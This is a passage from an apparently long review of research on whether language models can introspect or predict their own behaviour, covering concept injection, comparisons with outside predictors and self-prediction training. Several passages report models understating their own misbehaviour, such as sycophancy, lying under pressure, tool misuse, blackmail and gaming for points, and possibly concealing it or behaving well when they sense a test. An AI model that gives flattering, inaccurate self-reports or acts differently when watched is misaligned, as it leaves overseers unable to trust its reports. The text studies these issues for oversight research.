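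Song and colleagues acknowledge that larger, closed models might do better. I have a more serious doubt about the task. "Which sentence is a better English sentence?" is a question about English, so a model can answer it correctly while departing from its own probabilities. The largest models did this. From about 70 billion parameters upwards, their answers about grammar were more accurate than their probabilities. These models weren't failing to report their own tendencies, because the question wasn't about those tendencies. The experiment is good evidence that a model's opinions about language aren't simply read off from the probabilities with which it writes, but weaker evidence about what the model would say if asked what it would do.

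Controlling for similarity is still useful, but a near-twin is a very unusual outside predictor. If a model predicts its next word by simulating itself, a twin can simulate itself too and get the same word, so the twin would match the model's accuracy even though the model was using its own internal states. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) takes a similar middle position. It accepts that models are better at modelling themselves than other models, and attributes this to each model's access to the abstractions it has learned, but it doesn't conclude from these results that a model is aware of its own processing.

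Comparing the model with a twin mainly tests how the prediction works. Comparing it with an ordinary rival tests whether the model is a more useful source than the rival, which matters more to an experimenter who wants to know what the backup agent would do. A stricter repeat of the 2024 experiment would use both comparisons.

### Making the outsider's task easier or harder

*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) applied the comparison to sampling temperature. A model wrote a sentence at a low or high temperature and then judged which had been used. Other models judged the same sentence after seeing the same prompt. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for studying models' internals, models were no better at judging their own temperature than that of other models. They could apparently recognise erratic text, which any reader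 can do.

A comparison with an outside predictor can also miss real self-knowledge. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. The classifiers used the internal states of three models of similar size, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, as each processed the question. On the full test sets, a classifier that used another model's states usually did about as well as one that used the target model's own.

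The reason may be that the models mostly succeed and fail together. They agreed on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones, and where they agree, predicting whether one model is right also predicts whether the other is. When Ashuach and colleagues looked only at questions where one model was right and the other wrong, a model's own states had an advantage of about 5% on facts, but still none in mathematics. The factual advantage grew in the middle and later layers of the network, which fits the idea that each model has its own gaps in memory. These results concern what a classifier can extract from a model, which the model itself may be unable to report.

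This gives defenders of privileged access another reply to the grammar experiment. Song and colleagues dropped the easiest pairs but kept any on which at least 5% of the 21 models, meaning two or more, disagreed with the rest. The nonsense passages partly answer this objection. The backup agent would be better tested on logs about which sensible agents differ, such as one from a backup that finished with three warnings, than on the log of a backup that plainly failed.

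Singh and colleagues gave the outside predictor as little information as possible. They returned to the experiment on competing beliefs, in which a model might face a false claim about the capital of France. Models in that study had also learned from examples to classify which of their competing beliefs was stronger, and the original researchers took this as a sign of introspection. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers that saw only two names from the prompt, such as France and Rome.

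The classifiers predicted the strength of the true belief correctly 50% of the time for Llama 3 70B and 57% for Gemma 3 27B, compared with 46% and 48% for the models themselves. The comparison wasn't quite equal, because the models had 30 examples to learn from and the classifiers had up to 450. But it shows that much of the answer could be predicted from the names alone, so the models' success isn't evidence that they were introspecting.

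### Asking about AI agents in general

Blandfort and Pawar used no outside predictor. They asked a model about itself, and asked it the same question about "capable AI agents in general". If the answers about itself contain any self-knowledge, they should predict the model's behavior more accurately than the general answers do.

The nine evaluations cover demographic bias, sycophancy, factual knowledge, choosing a wrong answer to earn points, misusing tools under pressure, breaking an airline's rules, transferring customers to a human, lying under pressure, and extreme acts such as blackmail. Each evaluation is divided into conditions. In the sycophancy test, each condition is an academic subject, and its rate is how often the model abandons a correct answer in that subject when the user disagrees.

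The model predicts the rate for each condition, and the score is the correlation between predicted and measured rates. A model can therefore score well by predicting where it is most likely to give way, even if its predicted rates are all too high or too low. A model that gives the same number for every subject scores zero, as Llama-3.3-70B did by predicting a 0% chance of giving way throughout. The study had 12 model entries, made up of six small and mid-sized models and two entries each for Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, with reasoning on and off.

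| Information available | Whose behaviour the question concerns, or who answers | Mean correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | The model itself | +0.04 |
| Description of the situation | AI agents in general | +0.16 |
| The model's measured record in other conditions | The model itself | +0.19 |
| The same record | Claude Sonnet 4 answers as an outside analyst | +0.28 |
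| The exact test items | The model itself | +0.24 |
| The exact test items | AI agents in general | +0.28 |
| The exact test items | Other models, each answering about itself | +0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | Nobody answers | +0.53 |

More information improved the predictions, but naming the model as the subject didn't. The last two figures need care because they average over several models, and averages tend to beat individual guesses even when no single guesser knows more. A cleaner comparison checks whether each model's answers about itself, given with the test items in view, fit its own behaviour better than that of other models. The answers correlated at +0.27 with the model's own behaviour and +0.25 with that of other models. Blandfort and Pawar also had six models read one another's records, and the models predicted no better from their own record than from another model's.

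The wording of the questions about agents in general could have given them an unfair advantage. When the researchers rewrote the descriptions so that the word "you" did not appear before the final question, the general questions lost the advantage they had with a description alone. The correlations were +0.07 for questions about the model itself and +0.06 for questions about agents in general. The general question is therefore not always better, but in every version, asking about the model itself brought no detectable gain.

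### How much there was to know

A low correlation might only mean that the measurements are poor. If a rate comes from 20 questions, even someone who knew the model perfectly wouldn't match it exactly. Blandfort and Pawar therefore computed a noise ceiling, the correlation that a perfect predictor would achieve. They simulated measuring all the rates twice and took the square root of the correlation between the two simulated sets. They left out any combination of model and evaluation with a ceiling below 0.5, as well as cases where the behaviour never varied. When models saw the exact items, the correlation for their self-predictions was typically only 27% of the ceiling.

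It might also be that models behave so alike that there is nothing distinctive to know. To estimate this, let r be the correlation between a model's rates and the average rates of the other models, and c the noise ceiling. Then

share specific to the model = 1 − (r/c)².

For example, with r = 0.6 and c = 0.9, the share is 0.56. The share was about 0.04 for factual knowledge, where models find the same subjects hard, about 0.10 for picking wrong answers for points, 0.76 for demographic bias, and about 0.97 for breaking the airline's rules. These are upper limits, since some of what distinguishes a model may be irregular in ways it could never report.

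When the model could see the exact items, its self-predictions had the highest correlation on factual knowledge, at +0.43. But there was almost nothing specific to the model to predict there, and the question about agents in general did nearly as well, at +0.40. In the airline test, there was plenty specific to the model to predict, yet self-predictions reached only +0.11. That test is hard, however, because the model sees only the opening of a conversation that can run for 40 steps. Each correlation is also based on only seven conditions.

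The best sign of self-knowledge is a small correlation (+0.12) between a model's behaviour and its self-predictions from the exact items, which remained after the researchers allowed for the average behaviour of other models. The correlation came mostly from demographic bias and sycophancy. It could be due to careful reading of the items, which would help any model that did it.

Another result suggests where such a remainder might come from. On development data, the researchers showed each model the factual questions and asked how a different, named model would do. Each model's answers fitted its own behaviour (+0.28) better than the behaviour of the model it was describing (+0.21). The models seem to have tried the questions themselves and used their own performance to predict how others would do. This is a kind of self-simulation, though nobody had asked the models about themselves.

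### A flattering bias

Models did predict different rates for themselves than for AI agents in general. On the six evaluations where a high rate means harmful behaviour, the rates they predicted for themselves were 15 percentage points lower when they had only a description, and 9 points lower when they saw the exact items. On factual knowledge, where a high rate is good, they predicted slightly higher rates for themselves. Blandfort and Pawar added this analysis after seeing the test results, so it deserves a little less confidence than their planned comparisons.

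They conclude that a model's "I would not" should reassure nobody. That seems right, but a model's flattering prediction about itself isn't always less accurate than its prediction about AI agents in general. On picking wrong answers for points, the descriptions led models to overestimate the rate for agents in general by 31 points, but to underestimate their own by only 2. Across all nine evaluations, the typical error was similar, at 25 points for the model itself and 27 for agents in general. Asking about agents in general removes much of the bias towards predicting good behaviour, but leaves errors in both directions.

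Models might also know the truth and conceal it. In the test of tool misuse under pressure, every model said it would never misuse tools in any condition. The researchers tried a technique from surveys on embarrassing subjects, in which respondents say only how many items on a list apply to them. Comparing the counts for lists with and without the sensitive item gives an estimate of its rate without anyone having to admit to it. In the four evaluations where they tried this, the estimated rates had no correlation with behaviour. Asking in slang, with an assurance that models do this all the time, produced answers that correlated with behaviour for Llama 4 Maverick (+0.47), but not for the others. Concealment may explain some of the zeros, but it doesn't look like the main reason for the weak predictions.

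### Larger models

On the four evaluations where the comparison was possible, the three leading models' descriptions of themselves were no more accurate than those of smaller models (difference +0.02, 95% interval −0.12 to +0.17). When shown the exact items, the leading models scored +0.36 and the smaller ones +0.32, but they gained as much when predicting other models.

That interval is too wide to rule out a useful improvement. Across the 12 entries, models with more factual knowledge tended to describe themselves more accurately, but the correlation of 0.48 could easily be chance in a sample of that size. Blandfort and Pawar had planned to claim that scale brings no meaningful gain, but ended up claiming only that they had detected none. In several agentic tests, the leading models' rates of misbehaviour were also zero throughout, so there was no variation to predict. The study couldn't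 have detected whether these models behaved well because they recognised that they were being tested.

### When training changes the thing it describes

If models lack self-knowledge, they may be able to learn it. Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of their own behaviour to predict how much more often a model endorses a behaviour when that means saying yes than when it means saying no. Most models agree at similar rates overall but differ in this gap, so predicting it requires knowledge of the particular model.

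Training the models to describe the gap also changed the gap, so the researchers measured each model's behaviour again and compared its new predictions with both its old and new behaviour.

| Model | Correlation before training | After training, with new behaviour | After training, with old behaviour | Average change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.46 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.27 |
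| Gemma-4-31B | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.05 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.17 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.04 |

Qwen's predictions matched its old behaviour better than its new behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar say that Llama, whose behaviour changed most, also partly describes its old behaviour. Llama's predictions do still match that behaviour fairly well, but they match its new behaviour much better. This resembles the earlier finding that GPT-4o's predictions followed its altered behaviour. Learning to state certain rates may have pushed Llama's behaviour towards them, which would explain part of the match with its new behaviour.

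The gains were narrow, with no consistent improvement across models on factual knowledge or sycophancy. On demographic bias, Gemma's description of itself improved by 0.41. But the training had also made Gemma behave more like other models, so their average behaviour, which involves no self-knowledge, became a better predictor of Gemma's by 0.12. Subtracting this leaves a gain of 0.29 for Gemma's self-description.

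They then repeated the 2024 training on single prompts, which raised Llama's accuracy from 45.8% to 73.6% and Qwen3-30B's from 34.2% to 70.2%. But Llama's correlation when describing its general tendencies rose only from +0.18 to +0.19. Predicting a response to a particular prompt and describing general tendencies therefore seem to be separate abilities.

Blandfort and Pawar offer a hypothesis to explain this. As a model reads a prompt, its internal states already begin to encode its next word, so training only has to connect the model's report to those states. A rate across many situations isn't encoded in the states from any single prompt, so the model has to learn it as a separate fact. The backup question falls between these cases because it concerns one prompt, which favours simulation, but its answer is a rate over many runs, each involving long reasoning.

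### A checklist for positive claims

*The Quine Test* (2026) had models follow written descriptions of another model's behaviour and measured how closely they reproduced that behaviour. When the described model and an outside observer were given the same information and prompt, their descriptions both scored 0.798.

*Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026) tested whether models can name in advance the considerations their forecasts will depend on. The test requires a model to extract those considerations from the written reasoning, and if the same model also made the prediction, the two lists may match only because it uses the same phrases in both. When the researchers varied the three roles separately, the effect of self-knowledge was statistically significant in two of six combinations. The choice of extracting model had a much larger effect, changing scores by 6 to 14 points. Zeng and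 colleagues likewise found no consistent advantage for a model predicting itself. *Understanding AI from the Inside* summarises the field's findings as showing that privileged access is possible on some tasks under favourable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable.

The strongest positive result for predicting behaviour is still the 2024 result on short answers. The table lists the controls that a claim of privileged access should pass and how that result does on each.

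| Control | What it guards against | Short answers in Binder and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Beat a rule that uses only overall rates | Behaviour that hardly varies | Passes for some properties, fails for others, such as the third word |
| Compare the score with a noise ceiling | Mistaking poor measurement for ignorance | The calibration test measures how much answers vary, but there is no ceiling |
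| Ask the same question about AI agents in general | General knowledge of assistants | Not tried |
| Give another model the same information, in both directions | Facts that anyone could learn, and differences in ability | Passes clearly, except with GPT-3.5 |
| Use a near-twin as the rival | Similarity passing for self-knowledge | Not tried |
| Give a simple classifier the input alone | Clues in the wording of the question | The trained rival covers part of this |
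| Test cases where models behave differently | Shared behaviour hiding self-knowledge | Partly, through datasets that draw varied answers |
| Measure behaviour again after any training | A description of the old model, or a model that has become more typical | Passes, with an adjustment for predictability |
| Repeat the test on new kinds of case | A narrow skill or a lucky result | Passes on new short prompts, fails on long answers and shows no advantage on "Are you sure?" |

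## Checking whether reports depend on internal states

Comparisons with outside predictors use only a model's inputs and outputs. A more direct approach is to edit the model's internal activity instead of its prompt. If the model's reports about itself then change, the wording of the prompt can't be the reason.

### Injecting a concept

A language model processes text in a series of layers. For each token, every layer produces a long list of numbers called activations, which later layers use. Some patterns in these numbers correspond to concepts. To find the pattern for bread, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic recorded a model's activations just before it answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activations for 100 other words. Concept injection adds the resulting pattern v to the activations h while the model processes unrelated text, so that h becomes h + αv, where α sets the strength.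 If α is large enough, the model starts talking about bread unprompted.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey told Claude models that he would inject a "thought" on half of the trials, and asked whether they detected one and what it was about. A model succeeded only if it reported an injection before the concept appeared in its answer and then named the concept correctly. Otherwise, it could have inferred the injected concept from its own text, for example by seeing that it had written about bread, as any reader could.

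Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model, succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best combination of layer and injection strength. Each combination had 50 trials, so choosing the best one may make this figure slightly too high. Without an injection, the production models reported none in 100 trials, so their true false-alarm rate is probably below 3%. Opus often missed weaker injections, while stronger ones dominated its answers. In one failed trial, after an injection of "ocean", it said the ocean remained calm while denying that it had detected anything.

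Lindsey also tested two less interesting explanations. Injection might make a model more likely to answer yes in general, but it didn't increase yes answers to 20 questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater. The model might also claim to detect a thought as a way to bring up the injected concept, such as bread. But Opus still detected injections in 18% of 50 trials when the prompt invited it to discuss any concept if it detected nothing.

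### Words put in the model's mouth

Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to the test of belief, because it manipulates what the model observes about its own output. The experimenter shows the model a sentence and asks what word comes to mind, but writes the model's reply for it, for example "bread". The experimenter then asks whether the model meant to say that or it was an accident. Models usually answer, correctly, that it was an accident.

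Lindsey then injected the pattern for bread while the model was reading the sentence, before the planted reply. Opus 4.1 accepted the word as its own more often, and made up a reason why bread had come to mind. Injecting the pattern for an unrelated word had less effect. Injecting the bread pattern after the planted reply, while the model was reading the question about it, didn't make the model accept the word more often.

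The text of the conversation was the same with and without the injection, so the model must have used something it had computed earlier, which Lindsey describes as its prior intention. Its answer was still wrong, because the experimenter had supplied both the word and the apparent intention behind it, so a report can depend on an internal state without being true.

This affects when to question the backup agent. If the experimenter asks it right after a deletion whether it meant to delete the files, its answer can draw on activations from that run, whereas a prediction made in a fresh context has no earlier decision to draw on.

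### Modelling oneself and introspecting

Lindsey sets four conditions for introspective awareness. The model's description of its state must be accurate, and it must depend causally on that state. This dependence must be internal, so the model can't just be reading its own output. The model must also represent the state as its own. If an injection primes a model to say "love", the model could complete "I am thinking about" with that word without recognising anything about itself. Reporting whether it notices an unexpected thought requires a further step, but Lindsey acknowledges that his experiments give only indirect evidence that the model represents the state as its own.

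He uses the word introspection only for access to internal states. A statement such as "if I were given this log, I would delete the files" is about how the model would respond, and he prefers to call the ability to make such statements self-modelling, self-knowledge or self-simulation. A model can have this ability without examining the internal states involved. For instance, in earlier work on one Claude model, Lindsey and colleagues found that the mechanism for recognising whether the model knew about a person seemed to be separate from the one that retrieved facts about that person.

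In this terminology, counterfactual self-prediction tests self-modelling. Success at detecting injected concepts is therefore only weak evidence that a model can predict its own choices, and failure wouldn't rule this out. Opus 4.1 seems to use different mechanisms even across Lindsey's tasks. Injections about two-thirds of the way through the model worked best for the detection task, while injections just past the halfway point worked best for the planted replies.

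### Detecting a thought or noticing something odd

Later experiments suggest that models can often detect an injection without being able to identify the concept. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the detection task with 821 concepts. Counting only coherent answers, Qwen3-235B detected 53.9% of injections at its best layer and Llama 3.1 405B detected 31.7%. Neither gave a false alarm in the few dozen trials without an injection. But Qwen named the right concept at most 13.9% of the time and Llama at most 12.9%, and 74.8% of Qwen's wrong guesses were "apple". If the models had partly identified the injected concept, we would expect their wrong guesses to be related to it.

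Their controls also make the detection rates harder to interpret. At many layers, the models reported an injection into another model as readily as an injection into themselves. Even at a setting where Qwen distinguished the two, it agreed in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands. It reported injected thoughts more often than that, so a tendency to say yes to strange questions explains some, but not all, of the raw detection rate.

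Some evidence suggests that models' reports of injected concepts reflect more than a generic signal that something is wrong. *Latent Introspection* found that giving a model accurate information about how its introspection might work raised its sensitivity to earlier injections from 0.3% to 39.9%, with only 0.6% more false positives. The model's internal signals also carried some information about which of nine concepts the experimenters had injected. Lederman and Mahowald reply that an injection makes its concept more likely to come up whether or not the model recognises it. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traced a path through the network in which injected concepts suppress features that normally promote the answer "No". A general bias towards yes would not easily explain this, though the paper describes the setting as highly artificial.

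Singh and colleagues accept that models can detect injections and ask what this detection involves. They say introspection in a strong sense requires both privileged access and second-order computation, in which the report comes from a representation about another of the model's states. They compare this to a computer program that can obtain descriptions of the values in its memory, rather than only using them as an ordinary program does.

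Concept injection satisfies the requirement of privileged access, because the input stays the same and can't account for a change in the report. But it doesn't settle whether there is second-order computation, because a simple rule could output "my activations were altered" whenever certain numbers were unusually large. Such a rule would often be right, but we wouldn't call it self-monitoring.

In Lindsey's design, "someone altered my activations" and "something is odd" are also true on exactly the same trials. Singh and colleagues separated the two claims by adding trials in which they injected nothing and only the prompt pushed the model towards a concept. One such prompt told the model that it was obsessed with sushi and had to relate everything to it.

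Models often mistook prompt-only trials for injections. Given only the choice between an injection and nothing, Gemma 3 27B reported an injection on 48.5% of the prompt-only trials, compared with 10.9% of the real injections and none of the ordinary trials. One could defend these reports, since a prompt that demands an obsession with sushi does in some sense put a thought into the model's mind, and Gemma had no option to attribute the thought to the prompt. Singh and colleagues therefore ran a version with a third option, prompt manipulation. With one wording, Llama 3.1 70B answered as follows.

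| What the experimenters did | Reported nothing | Reported an injection | Reported prompt manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Injected a concept | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Pushed the concept in the prompt only | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

When Singh and colleagues injected a concept into Llama, the model clearly detected that something had happened, but it attributed this to the prompt almost as often as to an injection. This fits their explanation that Llama was responding to a general irregularity. However, it also missed an obvious instruction in more than half of the prompt-only trials, so some of its failure may come from misunderstanding the task.

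The choice of layer also weakens the comparison. The main experiments used the layer at which each model detected injections best, which for Llama was layer 2 of 80. An injection that early may resemble a change to the words themselves, which would make it especially hard to distinguish from a change to the prompt. Lindsey's most successful injections came much later in the network, in a Claude model that Singh and colleagues couldn't test. Singh and colleagues also point out that passing their test wouldn't prove second-order computation, and that a real monitor might represent its state correctly without identifying what caused it.

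### Reporting which belief dominates

Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues ran the experiment most relevant to belief. They made a model's knowledge compete with a false claim, such as that the capital of France is New York. The experiment seems to show models reporting how strongly they hold a belief.

The researchers took activations from the model's reasoning and inserted them into a separate run. A belief's dominance is the share of those activations that produced the belief's name. If 300 of 1,000 activations produced "Paris", Paris would score 0.3. The researchers sorted the scores for each belief into low, middle and high.

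In the self-report test, each model was given 30 questions, each with a label from 1 to 3 that supposedly described the activation of the model's "brain". It then had to label new questions without being told what the labels meant. Guessing would be right a third of the time, and both Gemma and Llama did better than that on factual questions. On a second task, which used sentences with ambiguous pronouns, Gemma did slightly worse than on the factual questions, and Llama did no better than chance.

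The simple classifiers that Singh and colleagues trained on the factual questions received only two names as input, represented by the numbers that the network assigns to them before it processes any context. This input didn't indicate whether the prompt contained a false claim, or whether it attributed the claim to an encyclopaedia or to Reddit.

| Predictor | Llama, true belief | Llama, false belief | Gemma, true belief | Gemma, false belief |
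|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model, original test | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Classifier, original test | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| The model, equal numbers of each label | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| Classifier, equal numbers of each label | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.50 |

The classifiers did at least as well in every comparison. Llama's best result, 0.54, fell to 0.39 when all labels were equally common, so part of that result probably came from favouring the most common label.

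This undercuts the claim that the models were reading off their beliefs. Although the labels came from internal states, a predictor may not need access to those states to get them right. Singh and colleagues suspect that the labels partly reflect how common the names are. A model may hold on to a fact about France more firmly than one about an obscure musician, and both the model and an outsider could learn from the 30 examples that famous names tend to get a particular label.

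The timing of the test is also a problem. The dominance scores described an earlier run in which the model had reasoned its way to an answer. It hadn't done that reasoning when it gave the labels, so the state it was supposed to report didn't yet exist. In Lindsey's terms, this is closer to self-modelling than to introspection.

Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues could answer that the classifiers had an easier task. The classifiers had 450 training examples, while the models had 30. Also, the full set of 900 examples seems to consist of 300 questions in three versions each. If Singh and colleagues split the examples at random without keeping the versions together, about three-quarters of the test examples had another version of the same question in the training set. The classifiers could then have memorised how particular names scored, which a model with 30 examples mostly couldn't do. A fairer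 comparison would give both the same 30 examples and test them on entirely new questions.

They could also say that the existence of a shortcut doesn't show that the models used it. Singh and colleagues accept this, since they claim only that the models could get these results without privileged access.

The strongest reply comes from an experiment in the original study, in which the researchers kept the text the same and injected an internal state that encoded the false answer. Gemma then labelled the false belief "high" 47% of the time, up from 17%, and Llama did so 24% of the time, up from 7%. They argue that a model relying only on the text wouldn't have changed its labels.

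Singh and colleagues respond that a model could be calculating the label from the names, and injecting "New York" would then disturb the calculation. That seems right. The injection shows that the labels depend on internal activity, as everything a model writes does, but not that they depend on how strongly the model holds the belief. A better test would keep the names fixed and change only the source of the claim. In Gemma, attributing a claim to an encyclopaedia instead of Reddit moved the median balance between the two beliefs by 0.18 towards the false one. If the model's labels followed such shifts more closely than the labels of another model given the same examples, that would be better evidence of privileged access.

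The doubts about self-report do not settle whether dominance drives the model's answers. But the evidence that it does is somewhat weaker than it looks from the success rates of 66.7% to 85.4%. Any shift in the odds towards the strengthened belief counts as a success, even if the answer stayed the same, and chance alone would produce such a shift half the time.

### Reports that follow the examples

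In *Self-Reports Do Not Identify Self-Models* (2026), Konrad injected joy, anger, fear or calm into three small open models and recorded their answers to introspective questions. He then asked each model, without any injection, what it would answer if someone injected, say, joy. In some prompts he included four example answers from a different emotion, such as anger.

He scored each prediction by counting the content words it shared with the real answers under anger, subtracting the number it shared with the real answers under joy, and adjusting for length. A positive score means the prediction was closer to the answers under anger, the wrong emotion.

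| Prompt | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | −0.025 | −0.022 | −0.012 |
| Examples from the wrong emotion | +0.030 | +0.044 | +0.114 |
| For comparison, the real answers under the right emotion | −0.957 | −0.751 | −0.900 |

The misleading examples pulled all three models towards the wrong emotion. When the models first had to state correctly which emotion the examples came from, the pull almost disappeared. A false label produced a pull in Gemma and Llama, but not in Qwen. Konrad concludes that accuracy with one set of examples isn't enough, because a model may be following whichever evidence the prompt presents as relevant.

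The row without examples may be more informative, because nothing there could mislead the models. Their predictions were still only 1% to 3% as far towards the right emotion as their real answers were. Counting shared words is a crude measure, since two joyful answers can use different words, but the models showed little sign of any self-knowledge that the examples could have overridden.

An experimenter who gives the backup agent examples of its past behaviour before asking for a prediction should repeat the question with examples from a different agent. If the prediction moves towards the other agent's behaviour, the first prediction may have come mostly from the examples. A more demanding check tests whether the prediction and the deletion share an internal cause. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) has begun to test this for simple preferences in one family of models.

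## Training models to predict themselves

If models predict their own flips poorly, an experimenter can try to teach them. The experimenter can easily collect training data by running the model on an original prompt and an edited one and recording whether its usual answer changed. They then fine-tune the model to give that result when asked whether the edit would change its answer. The backup agent, for instance, would see the original log and a description of the failure line, and learn to answer yes. Finally, the experimenter tests whether the model predicts correctly for edits that weren't in its training data.

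Fine-tuning a model to predict its behaviour can also change that behaviour, because it adjusts the same weights that produce it. An agent that has learned to say it would keep the files after a failed backup may become more careful about backups in general, so its training labels no longer describe what it would do. Blandfort and Pawar found that one of their trained models made predictions that matched its old behaviour better than its new behaviour. The drift isn't always large enough to matter. Zeng and colleagues refreshed the labels during training to keep up with the changing model, and it made no significant difference.

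### Predicting the effect of a hint

The simplest version uses a multiple-choice question with a hint attached, such as "The answer is B". *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* recorded how removing the hint changed a model's most likely answer. The paper then trained the model on about 12,600 such cases to say whether its answer would change and what it would be. For comparison, it also trained a second model on the same cases.

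| Model to predict | The model itself, untrained | The model itself, trained | The other model, trained on the same cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8.9% | 83.4% | 58.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.1% | 63.8% | 56.7% |

Before training, Qwen's answer changed in about two-thirds of cases, but Qwen predicted a change in only 8.6% of cases. After training, each model predicted its own behavior better than the other model did, which the paper presents as evidence of privileged access.

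A prediction counted as correct only if it included the new answer, which favours self-prediction. A model can find out what it would say without the hint by answering the question, but another model that does this will often choose a different letter. Llama's advantage nearly disappeared in predicting whether its answer would change at all, which is what a test of belief needs. Llama scored 74.2 in predicting itself and Qwen scored 71.3 in predicting Llama, on a scale where 100 is perfect and changed and unchanged answers count equally. Qwen kept a large advantage in predicting its own changes, scoring 87.0 to Llama's 70.5.

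### Edits to ordinary conversations

A hint is a single known cue, and a model could learn a rule about hints without learning much else about its behaviour. To get more varied examples, Karvonen and colleagues built CHIVE, a pipeline that looks for odd behaviour in responses to prompts, mostly from real users' chats, and works out what causes it. CHIVE samples 30 responses to each prompt, and an investigator model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, picks out something unexpected. The investigator then tries 5 to 15 edits to the prompt, with a new batch of responses for each, and a judge scores how well the results support its explanation. A cheaper version used for training data sampled 10 responses per prompt and cost about 90 cents per investigation.

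In one investigation, Gemma made a mistake about the randomNum function in 26 of 30 runs, but in only 1 of 30 after the pipeline renamed the inputs, min and max. Renaming only max cut the error rate to about 17%, and renaming only min cut it to about 7%, so the error depended mostly on the two names appearing together. Calling the inputs "upper" and "lower" still produced the error 57% of the time. Adding a comment that explained what each input did only reduced the rate to 73%, and removing all the surrounding code didn't reduce it.

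The causes of a model's choices are often hard to find in what it writes. When Qwen3-8B had to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them, it always chose *Phineas and Ferb*, and its written reasoning mentioned that the show had been a big hit. When the pipeline moved the show from the top of the list to the bottom, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 runs.

The pipeline turns each investigation into up to four claims, each that a particular edit would change the rate of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. Up to two are true (the edit shifted the rate by at least 50 points) and up to two are false (it shifted the rate by 15 points or less). The false claims are plausible because each describes an edit that the investigator thought was worth trying.

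### Reading activations didn't help

Karvonen and colleagues first checked whether tools that read a model's activations would help an outside observer judge these claims. The observer, Claude Opus 4.8, read the conversation and estimated how likely each claim was to be true. Its AUROC score is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen true claim above a randomly chosen false one, so guessing would score 0.5.

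| What the observer could use | AUROC for claims about Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|
| The conversation alone | 0.814 |
| An activation oracle as well, which answers questions about activations | 0.810 |
| A natural-language autoencoder as well, which describes activations in words | 0.808 |
| A sparse autoencoder as well, which breaks activations into labelled features | 0.812 |

None of the tools helped. This was also true for claims about Qwen3-8B and when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro was the observer. Gemini did much worse with the natural-language autoencoder, falling from 0.793 to 0.654.

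The tools' output usually included both the edited detail and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. The descriptions the observer read stated the cause for only three of 479 edits that changed Gemma's behaviour. In one example, the user hadn't named a Twitch channel, and Gemma filled in "xqc", which it had copied from a default setting in an unrelated tool. The descriptions were full of references to famous streamers, and the observer wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference.

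The observer could only read activations, because changing them would have been close to running the experiment. The result is still a reason for caution when looking for beliefs inside the network. A tool might correctly show that the backup agent represents the backup as having run, but not whether the decision to delete depends on that representation.

### Training on the claims

Karvonen and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B on roughly 37,000 claims about itself, and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B on roughly 40,000. Opus had investigated the small model, so the small model might simply have picked up some of Opus's skill. To avoid this, they had the large model investigate itself. In each example, the model saw its own earlier response and answered yes or no to a claim about it.

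To see how well the skill carried over, they tested both models on hints, which the training hadn't targeted. The hint was either a user's opinion about who was in the wrong in a personal story or a cue attached to an exam question. It had changed the model's answer in half the cases and left it the same in the other half. Each cell below shows how often the predictor predicted a change when the hint had changed the answer, followed by how often it predicted one when the hint hadn't.

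| Model and hint | The model, untrained | The model, trained | Claude Opus 4.8 as outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, user's opinion | 100% / 100% | 82% / 9% | 67% / 12% |
| Qwen3-8B, exam cue | 99% / 99% | 83% / 53% | 75% / 10% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, user's opinion | 0% / 0% | 11% / 0% | 32% / 3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, exam cue | 19% / 1% | 45% / 1% | 62% / 3% |

Before training, the small model answered yes to almost every question, while the large one almost always answered no. Training improved both. The small model did better than Opus at predicting when a user's opinion had swayed it, but the large model still missed most cases where a hint had changed its answer.

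On new claims from the pipeline, both trained models came within 0.03 AUROC of Opus. This held even for conversations from an automated auditing tool, which differed from the training data. When the researchers restored the claims they had filtered out for quality, the trained models outscored Opus by 0.015 and 0.033. Most of that advantage came from behaviours with vague causes, where a record of the model's past behaviour may be more useful than careful reading.

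Training models to explain their behaviour in their own words worked less well. The trained models gave confident, specific explanations that were often wrong. The explanations helped weak observers predict the models' behaviour but misled strong ones.

The gains also didn't depend on a model predicting itself. Karvonen and colleagues trained both Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on 23,944 claims about Qwen, then repeated this with the same number of claims about Llama. Neither model predicted itself better than the other model predicted it.

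### Explanations that follow the changed model

Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, tested whether a trained model describes its present behaviour or its past behaviour. Their training minimises a loss with two parts:

L(M) = E[−log p_M(e | q)] + λ E[KL(p₀(y | x) ‖ p_M(y | x))].

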